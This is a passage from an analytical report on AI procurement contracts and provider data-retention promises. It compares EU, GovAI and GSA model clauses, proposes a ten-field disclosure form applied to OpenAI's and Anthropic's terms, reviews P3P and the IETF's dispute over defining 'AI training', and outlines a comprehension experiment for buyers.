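| EU model clauses (2025) | Public-sector buyers and experts, with European Commission support | Use is voluntary, and the parties complete the annexes | Limits on using the buyer's data sets, with personal data left to the rest of the contract | European public bodies |
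| GovAI vendor agreement | A coalition of public bodies | Each agency can edit the template | The agency's edited copy | Mostly American state and local governments |
| Common Paper and Bonterms | Private publishers working with lawyers | The standard terms stay fixed, and changes go on a cover page | The fixed terms plus the choices on the cover page | Companies that buy and sell software |

The EU's standard clauses come in a full version for high-risk AI systems and a lighter one for the rest. Both focus on matters that the EU's AI Act regulates, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. They leave payment, liability and data protection to the main contract. A city that attaches the clauses and assumes they cover data retention is probably mistaken, and still needs a data processing agreement that says how long the supplier keeps prompts.

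The GovAI approach suits agencies whose needs differ, but every edit loses some of the benefit of a standard. If a few hundred agencies each adjust the paragraph on data, a vendor has to read a few hundred paragraphs, and the kind of variations that helped create the pari passu problem can arise again. Common Paper and Bonterms limit this by keeping the deal's particulars on the cover page, so a lawyer who knows the standard terms can go straight to that page to see what the customer agreed to. The contract also names the version of the terms it uses, so later releases don't change the contract.

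Open Contracting offers advice rather than a finished set of clauses. It says a good contract is short and clear, and warns that even the strictest one won't remove every risk. Demands that vendors can't meet may lengthen the negotiation or end it. For an off-the-shelf product, the gap analysis Open Contracting suggests is likely to be more useful than a model contract the vendor will refuse to sign.

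### Who adopts them

Published clauses may go unused. No public count seems to exist of how many contracts include any of the sets in the table, and the GovAI Coalition's membership is a poor measure of how many contain its vendor agreement. Model clauses also don't help when a city employee buys a chatbot on a payment card, because the only contract is the vendor's.

GSA has more leverage. It planned to add its clause on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which many companies sell to federal agencies. Companies that want those sales have a strong incentive to accept the clause. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) notes that GSA had spent about a decade bringing its software terms closer to commercial ones, so the clause is a change of direction.

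If enough large providers build a product that satisfies the clause, other buyers may get some of the same protections without asking. Providers could equally sell a separate government product at a higher price.

### Whether fixed terms can follow changing models

Sellers objected to these terms, and some of their objections are good. The contractors who sign with the government often don't run the model. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to federal agencies, pointed out that a firm that builds a product on someone else's model can't stop the provider's staff from reviewing content. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* said that developers train some safety mechanisms into a model and can't easily separate them or switch them off for one customer. GovWin's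 *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported the worry that providers update their models so often that small contractors would struggle to send notices about each change.

The drafts also tried to bind companies that had not signed the contract. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June draft's duties had to pass down the whole supply chain, including to model developers who might not be party to the main contract. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It is hard to see how a developer could promise to protect data it never receives. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia argued instead that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

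GSA accepted a fair amount of this. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists concessions already in the June draft, including an exception for trade secrets and a chance for contractors to correct a breach before termination. In the final version, the duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. According to Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Palantir, which had called for GSA to withdraw the rule, didn't comment on the result. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but still thought parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of government work.

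A standard clause can change fairly quickly when its publisher is paying attention. GSA went through three versions of its clause in about seven months, while the bond market took three years to begin correcting one sentence.

A provider could object that seven months is still too slow. Anthropic's retention rule of June 2026 came with a new model, and a clause that banned all retention would have kept its users off that model from the first day. That is a real drawback, but it is also what a buyer who signed such a clause had asked for. Without the clause, the provider's new rule would apply before anyone at the hospital had considered it. A clause could also allow for safety monitoring within limits, by letting the provider keep flagged content for a stated purpose and a maximum period, with written notice before either changes.

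GSA's rules don't require a contractor to keep the same model. Before withdrawing one, however, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both the old model and its replacement for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava recommends using this period to run the same test cases through both models and compare failures, speed and cost. If a provider further up the supply chain decides to retire the model, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it is available.

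The timing can work in practice. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A contractor that took all five business days to forward the notice would have left the agency nearly eight weeks. A shorter notice from another provider could leave the agency much less time without the contractor breaking the clause.

The notice rules are weaker on data. A contractor has seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens the model's safeguards, or makes its answers worse or less truthful. The period starts when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may not hear about it until after it has happened. The list of reportable changes doesn't mention data retention. If a provider started keeping suspicious prompts for two years to catch hackers, it would arguably have strengthened its safeguards, so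 this rule wouldn't require anyone to tell the agency. A private buyer who borrows the wording should add changes to retention, training and human review to the list.

Zava acknowledges that private buyers can't assume they have GSA's bargaining power. A small clinic that sends OpenAI a deletion clause naming caches and embeddings will probably get a link to the standard terms. The clinic can still use the clause as a checklist to find out which items the standard terms don't settle.

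Large buyers, by contrast, may obtain the wording they want and still misunderstand it. The final GSA clause relies on "material", "reasonable efforts", "best efforts" and "to the extent necessary". Lawyers like these phrases because they leave room for unforeseen circumstances, and "primarily intended for commercial advantage" leaves similar room. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, mostly on whether the duties were workable or fair. It could also have given a few contracting officers and contractors the same ten situations and asked whether each required a notice.

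## A clearer vocabulary for provider commitments, and how to test it

If GSA had asked contracting officers to judge ten situations, it would have learned where its wording failed, but not what to write instead. One possible replacement is a ten-field form that a provider or AI vendor fills in for each commitment. The form is a new proposal based on the misreadings described so far. No seller uses it and nobody has tested it, so it may work no better than the phrases it would replace.

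### The ten fields

| Field | What the seller states | A misreading it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data covered | Which content and which metadata | A law firm assumes "your data" includes the results of safety classifiers |
| 2. Who holds it, and where | Each company with a copy, and the region | A partner hears that the model provider keeps nothing and concludes that the AI vendor keeps nothing either |
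| 3. Purpose | Each permitted use, with training, evaluation and product improvement listed separately | A customer takes "no generative training" to rule out a model that suggests emoji |
| 4. Length of time | A period for each kind of data, or the event that ends it | A buyer thinks "zero" covers an uploaded file |
| 5. Who or what may read it | Staff, contractors and software | A buyer takes "your own keys" to mean that the provider can't read the data |
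| 6. Exceptions and triggers | What ends the ordinary treatment, and what happens then | A security firm doesn't expect the provider to keep flagged prompts for two years |
| 7. Products and models | Everything the commitment applies to, by name | Lawyers using a chat application assume that their developers' API terms cover them |
| 8. Notice and exit | How much warning the buyer gets of a change, and whether it can leave | A hospital assumes that zero data retention (ZDR) will extend to the next model |
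| 9. Evidence | What the buyer can check, and what an outsider has checked | A buyer treats a security-only SOC 2 report as proof that the supplier deletes prompts |
| 10. Binding document | The signed document that contains the promise | A buyer relies on a sales slide that the contract replaces |

The seller can't leave any field out, a rule borrowed from privacy labels. If its terms don't settle something, it writes "not stated". Each company that holds a copy fills in its own form, so a law firm buying from a vendor would receive one form for the vendor and another for the model provider.

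The last three fields go beyond most privacy labels, which describe what a company does today. A buyer with a three-year contract also needs to know what happens when the company changes its practices.

### OpenAI's ZDR setting, rewritten

This version uses OpenAI's published terms as of autumn 2026. A customer's own amendment could differ.

| Field | OpenAI's ZDR setting |
|---|---|
| 1. Data covered | Prompts and responses. Account, usage and billing data are outside it, and classifier results appear to be. |
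| 2. Who holds it, and where | OpenAI holds whatever remains. It promises a storage region only if the customer has set one up. Operators of remote tools hold what they receive. |
| 3. Purpose | Caches speed up later requests, and stored files make features work. OpenAI does not train on the content. |
| 4. Length of time | Abuse logs and saved responses: none. Caches: up to 24 hours. Background responses: about 10 minutes. Spoken output: 1 hour. Files, saved conversations and batch jobs: until the customer deletes them. |
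| 5. Who or what may read it | Software scans images and files on arrival. Staff may view images it flags. Other access: not stated. |
| 6. Exceptions and triggers | OpenAI keeps an image if its classifier detects possible child abuse. |
| 7. Products and models | API endpoints that OpenAI marks as eligible, in projects where ZDR is on. |
| 8. Notice and exit | OpenAI gives written notice before withdrawing ZDR from a model. Minimum notice and right to leave: not stated. |
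| 9. Evidence | An account page displays the setting, but not what OpenAI has stored. |
| 10. Binding document | The customer's agreement and ZDR amendment. The online documentation binds OpenAI only if these refer to it. |

OpenAI keeps the text of ordinary API questions and answers only in an encrypted cache, for up to a day. It keeps uploaded files and saved conversations until the customer deletes them, and staff may look at images that might show child abuse.

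The second field covers where content is stored, which a retention promise usually leaves out. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose where it stores their content, and charges 10% more for this on models released since 5 March 2026. For regions outside the United States, the customer also needs OpenAI's approval for its stricter data controls and must sign a further amendment. A German hospital's uploaded files would still be stored in some location under ZDR, though the hospital might assume that ZDR made location irrelevant.

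The buyer can turn each "not stated" into a question for the provider. A procurement officer who knows nothing about endpoints could ask OpenAI to complete the fifth and eighth rows.

### Anthropic's default for Covered Models, rewritten

| Field | Anthropic's default for Covered Models |
|---|---|
| 1. Data covered | Prompts and outputs. Metadata: not stated. |
| 2. Who holds it, and where | Anthropic, for its own platform. Amazon for Bedrock, and Google for the version of Claude that Google manages. Microsoft Foundry: not stated. |
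| 3. Purpose | Finding misuse, including patterns that appear only across many requests. The commercial terms separately bar training on customer content. |
| 4. Length of time | At least 30 days, followed by automatic deletion. |
| 5. Who or what may read it | Automated safety systems. A small group of approved reviewers may also read it through a controlled process, for example after a flag. |
| 6. Exceptions and triggers | Anthropic keeps data longer if its systems flag it (up to two years under its general policy), if it is part of a safety investigation, or if the law requires it. Eligible customers can apply for temporary ZDR or for storage in their own cloud account. |
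| 7. Products and models | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, on every platform that offers them. |
| 8. Notice and exit | Anthropic adds models to a public list. Minimum notice: not stated. Customers can stay on older models under their existing terms. |
| 9. Evidence | Anthropic logs each time a person reads the data, and reviewers can't alter the log. Eligible customers can get access logs of their own. |
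| 10. Binding document | The policy is on two help pages. Whether they bind Anthropic depends on the customer's contract. |

Anthropic, or the cloud company that supplies the model, keeps business customers' prompts and outputs from Fable and Mythos models for at least 30 days so software can check them for misuse. Approved staff may read some of them, and Anthropic may keep flagged material for up to two years.

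Filling in the fourth field exposed a small conflict. Anthropic's Covered Models page gives the period as "at least 30 days", which is a minimum, while the help article it links to gives Anthropic's period as simply 30 days, which reads like a fixed term. A buyer that has to delete client data after 30 days should ask which applies.

Anthropic's default is much less protective than OpenAI's ZDR for a company that sends plain questions, but the difference is smaller for one whose software mostly uploads files.

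### Replacing "zero", "never" and "train"

Sellers will go on using short phrases, so the phrases need repair too.

A replacement for "zero" should name the company, the data and the time limit. "Never" is hard to guarantee because a company can revise its terms and must obey court orders, such as the one to preserve ChatGPT logs. A seller could instead limit the promise to the length of the contract and name the events that would override it.

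"Train" covers too many activities. For example, Anthropic's notice about its training data counts fine-tuning as part of model training, but under its business terms, fine-tuning for one customer doesn't violate a ban on training. The simplest fix is to name the activity, such as changing a model's parameters or measuring how well it performs.

| Current phrase | Possible replacement, for a provider whose terms match it |
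|---|---|
| "Zero data retention" | "We delete your prompts and our answers within 24 hours. We keep uploaded files until you delete them." |
| "Our staff never read your data" | "During this contract, our staff will not read your prompts unless our software flags them or a court orders us to." |
| "We do not train on your data" | "We will not use your prompts, your files or our answers to change the parameters of any model, including classifiers, or to measure a model's quality. If you rate an answer, we may train on that conversation." |

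These are longer and will look worse on a sales page. They also include admissions that a competitor with the same practices might leave out, which puts the first company to adopt them at a disadvantage.

### P3P and the Data Privacy Vocabulary

People have tried to standardize this kind of language before. In 2002, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which defined the privacy codes that Internet Explorer read.

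More than 20 years ago, P3P defined five values for retention. The strictest, "no-retention", let a site keep information only for the brief time it needed during a single online interaction and banned logging it. That is stricter than what most AI providers now mean by "zero data retention". Another value, "indefinitely", described open-ended retention more plainly than modern sales pages do.

P3P failed less because of its definitions than because websites had a reason to publish whatever code got their cookies accepted. Internet Explorer was the only major browser that made much use of the codes, and it used them mostly to block cookies. Pedro Leon, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues checked the short codes of 33,139 websites for *Token Attempt* (2010) and found errors in 11,176. Thousands of sites used identical invalid codes that other people had recommended as a way around the blocking. Cranor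 had chaired the group that wrote the P3P specification, so she had no obvious motive to make it look bad. Microsoft later dropped support, and the W3C declared P3P obsolete in 2018.

A ten-field form could have the same problem if sellers benefit from filling it in and face no consequences for wrong answers. The ninth and tenth fields are meant to address this, though a seller could fill those in wrongly too. A buyer who attaches the form to the contract at least has a claim if an answer turns out to be false.

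The Data Privacy Vocabulary is a more recent attempt, from a W3C community group that began work in 2018. It is a large catalogue of terms for how organisations handle data, including purposes, recipients, storage locations and legal grounds. It treats time better than P3P did, with separate terms for a fixed period, a period that ends with an event (such as "until the customer deletes it"), and an endless one.

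The vocabulary is built for software and compliance specialists, and a procurement officer would get little from reading it. It also doesn't require an organisation to describe any particular practice, so a vendor could publish a record that used the vocabulary correctly but omitted its own database. The vocabulary would be more useful for coding the answers to the ten fields. If vendors all used its terms, a buyer's software could compare 30 forms and find the vendors that keep files longest.

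### The IETF's dispute over "AI training"

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has been working on AI vocabulary since early 2025. Its AI Preferences group wants to let website owners attach instructions such as "no AI training" to what they publish. The work covers public web pages, not customers' prompts, but it has produced an unusually detailed public record of people trying to agree on what "training" means.

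They have found it hard. The group's page, the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, shows that the deadline for the vocabulary moved from August 2025 to August 2026. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026), a note from a European think tank, reports that participants had disputed every category in the draft before the group met in Zürich in October 2025.

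The draft assumed that training a model and using it were separate stages. Representatives of a search company then explained that ordinary web search depends heavily on training models on the pages in its index. A website owner who allowed search but refused training would have been asking for something the company couldn't deliver.

The participants also disagreed about whether to call the search category "search". Some thought the familiar word would create "a false sense of certainty", because people mean very different things by it. They used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder. An AI provider could similarly rename zero data retention "Retention Setting B" so that buyers wouldn't assume they already understood it, though its sales staff would presumably object.

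By November the group had failed to agree on a final text and was "back to square one" (IETF, *Session Summary*, 2025). The following March, its chairs proposed reducing the disputed terms to a minimum (IETF, *Session Summary*, 2026).

The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe the main argument about training, which was whether its definition should cover AI models in general or only those that generate content or are designed to do so. Supporters of the broad version feared a "bait-and-switch", in which a company trains a model for some other purpose and later uses it to generate text. Others worried that a broad definition would cover spam filters and software that detects child abuse images. Participants polled in the room strongly favoured the broad version. The next day the group agreed to drop the words "weights" and "parameters", partly to avoid technical loopholes.

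That agreement didn't last. The August draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) brought back both the parameters and the limit to generative models. Keller and Thomson revised the definition again in September.

| Version | What counts as AI training | Does it cover a classifier trained to detect abuse? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Using an asset to produce or refine an AI model | Yes |
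| August 2026 | Using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content | No |
| September 2026 | The same for a "generative AI model", leaving out models used only for non-generative tasks | No, explicitly |

The September definition is reasonable for a newspaper, which mostly worries about models that rewrite its articles. It would suit a contract poorly because it wouldn't cover models like the one behind Slack's emoji suggestions. The draft could also mislead readers because permission for search overrides a refusal of AI training. A website that allows search and refuses training has still agreed to the training of models used only for search.

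On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would honour a shared signal for opting out of AI training. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, by Kelley of Anthropic, describes how a website would add the signal to robots.txt, the file that gives instructions to web crawlers. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) points out that it could become the standard in practice because of the four companies' size.

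The signal already seems to mean slightly different things at different companies. Cooper writes that it relies on the group's definition of AI training. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes it as covering "foundational generative AI training", which might or might not include later fine-tuning. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google will also apply it to grounding, in which Gemini consults a page to support an answer without changing any parameters. A publisher who knows only Google's version could wrongly conclude that adding the signal will also stop OpenAI from consulting its pages.

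As of early November, Cooper reported progress towards agreement on "AI training" and a mostly provisional agreement on "search", with some wording still under discussion. What companies may do with content outside training was still in dispute, as it had been since at least mid-2025, when Open Future found two positions on the subject irreconcilable. The IETF group's charter excludes enforcement and the auditing of AI training, so even a finished vocabulary would leave a buyer's ninth field empty.

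Two of the group's ideas would work well in contracts. The first is that a website's preference can be "allowed", "disallowed" or "unknown", and silence counts as unknown. This is better than letting each side assume that silence favours it. The second is the draft's rule that when statements conflict, the most restrictive one normally applies. A contract could adopt the same rule for retention, so that if Anthropic promises 30 days on one page and at least 30 on another, the customer would get 30 days.

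### An experiment with procurement and legal staff

None of these efforts tested whether professional buyers understand the result. Testing this would be fairly cheap compared with a single disputed contract.

Researchers would recruit procurement and legal staff who have bought software in the past two years and randomly assign them to two groups. One group would see a provider's current wording, such as a promise of zero data retention on a sales page. The other would see the ten fields and the two-sentence summary. Both groups could open the provider's full documentation, because otherwise the second group might score higher only because it had more facts.

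The provider should be an invented one whose terms closely follow a real company's, so that nobody can answer from memory. Wu and colleagues did the same with their browser. A lawyer and an engineer would each write an answer key and discard any question on which they disagreed. The questions could look like these:

| Situation | Correct answer | A wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A developer uploads a lease in March and nobody deletes it. Does the provider still have it in June? | Yes | Too much trust |
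| A classifier flags a clinical photograph as possible child abuse. May an employee of the provider look at it? | Yes | Too much trust |
| The software sends a question to another company's tool. Does the provider's ZDR setting make that company delete it? | No | Too much trust |
| A lawyer asks one plain text question. Can the provider still retrieve the answer a month later? | No | Too much alarm |
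| The provider caches a prompt for a day. May it train a model on the prompt? | No | Too much alarm |
| The provider releases a new model without ZDR. Does a customer on the old model lose ZDR? | No | Too much alarm |

Half of the questions have a reassuring answer, so a participant can't do well by distrusting everything. Participants can also answer "can't tell", which researchers should count separately from a wrong answer because a buyer who can't tell may ask the provider before signing.

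After each answer, participants would rate their confidence and estimate how many out of 100 people in the same job would choose the same answer. Comparing the estimate with the group's real answers would measure false consensus bias, as Solan and colleagues did with judges. A form would solve only part of the problem if it raised accuracy but left participants just as confident in their remaining wrong answers.

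A small pilot should come first, with perhaps 20 people explaining each phrase in their own words. Tang and colleagues used this method to write the incorrect answer choices for their survey. The pilot would also catch misunderstandings like the one about "closed" systems.

The number of participants depends on how large an improvement the researchers want to be able to detect. Suppose 50% of people answer a question correctly with the current wording and 65% do with the ten fields. The researchers use a two-sided test at the 5% level, which corresponds to a value of 1.96 in the standard formula. They also want 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, which corresponds to 0.84. The number needed in each group is:

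n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)²

n = 7.84 × 0.4775 ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 166.4

That rounds up to 167 people per group, or 334 in total. A slightly different version of the formula gives 170. The 50% is a guess, since nobody has measured it, but a different starting figure doesn't change the answer much. Detecting a rise from 70% to 85% would take about 118 people per group. Detecting a smaller improvement takes many more people, about 385 per group for a rise from 50% to 60%.

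These figures are for one question and for all participants together. To draw separate conclusions about lawyers and procurement staff, researchers would need 167 lawyers and 167 procurement staff in each group, or 668 people in total. If they tested ten questions separately and adjusted for the higher chance of a fluke result, they would need about 283 people per group. Naming one main measure in advance, such as the average score, would require fewer participants.

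Recruiting participants would be the hard part. EDUCAUSE got 270 responses from its members in three days, so an association of procurement officers could plausibly supply enough people. Lawyers are harder to recruit, and Arbel and Hoffman's experiment included only 48 lawyers and judges. Researchers should take at most two people from each organisation, because colleagues may have had the same training.

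With more money, a third group could read the content of the ten fields as ordinary paragraphs. This would show whether any improvement came from the layout or from telling people more. Researchers could also repeat the questions three months later without showing the terms again, since developers often work from memory.

### Length, vagueness and sellers who refuse

Ten fields are a lot to read in place of three words, but each completed form is less than a tenth as long as the average AI privacy policy that Tao and colleagues measured. An employee with a payment card will probably read only the summary, so it carries the same risk as a layered notice. The summary therefore has to include the exception most likely to matter, even if that makes it less attractive. The experiment could also test whether a two-sentence summary is enough by giving one group only the summary.

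A table can also make vague terms look exact. For OpenAI's default logs, a cell containing only "30 days" would leave out the company's right to keep them longer where "reasonably necessary". The person filling in the form should copy phrases like this word for word, because any paraphrase will sound more definite than the original. The term will still be vague, but the buyer can see that and decide whether to negotiate.

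Many sellers will refuse to fill in the form, some of them for good reasons. Their lawyers will see each of the ten fields as another statement that could be wrong, and a provider with thousands of customers doesn't want a different form for each. A large provider might agree to publish one form per setting but add that its ordinary terms prevail, which would leave the tenth field close to worthless. A small clinic can't do much about this, but it can fill in the form itself from the public documents, as in the two examples above, and email it to the provider for correction. Filling in the two examples took some patience even though those companies publish a great deal, and it would be much harder to do for an AI vendor with one page of marketing.

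The definitions will also go out of date. Anthropic's list of Covered Models grew from two to six in five months. Rijo reports that Microsoft will stop honouring some websites' older opt-outs on 1 March 2027 unless the sites switch to the new signal. An undated form could therefore do more harm than a slogan, because readers would trust its details. Each form should carry its date, the version of the terms behind it, and an expiry date. Six months seems about right for products that change this fast.
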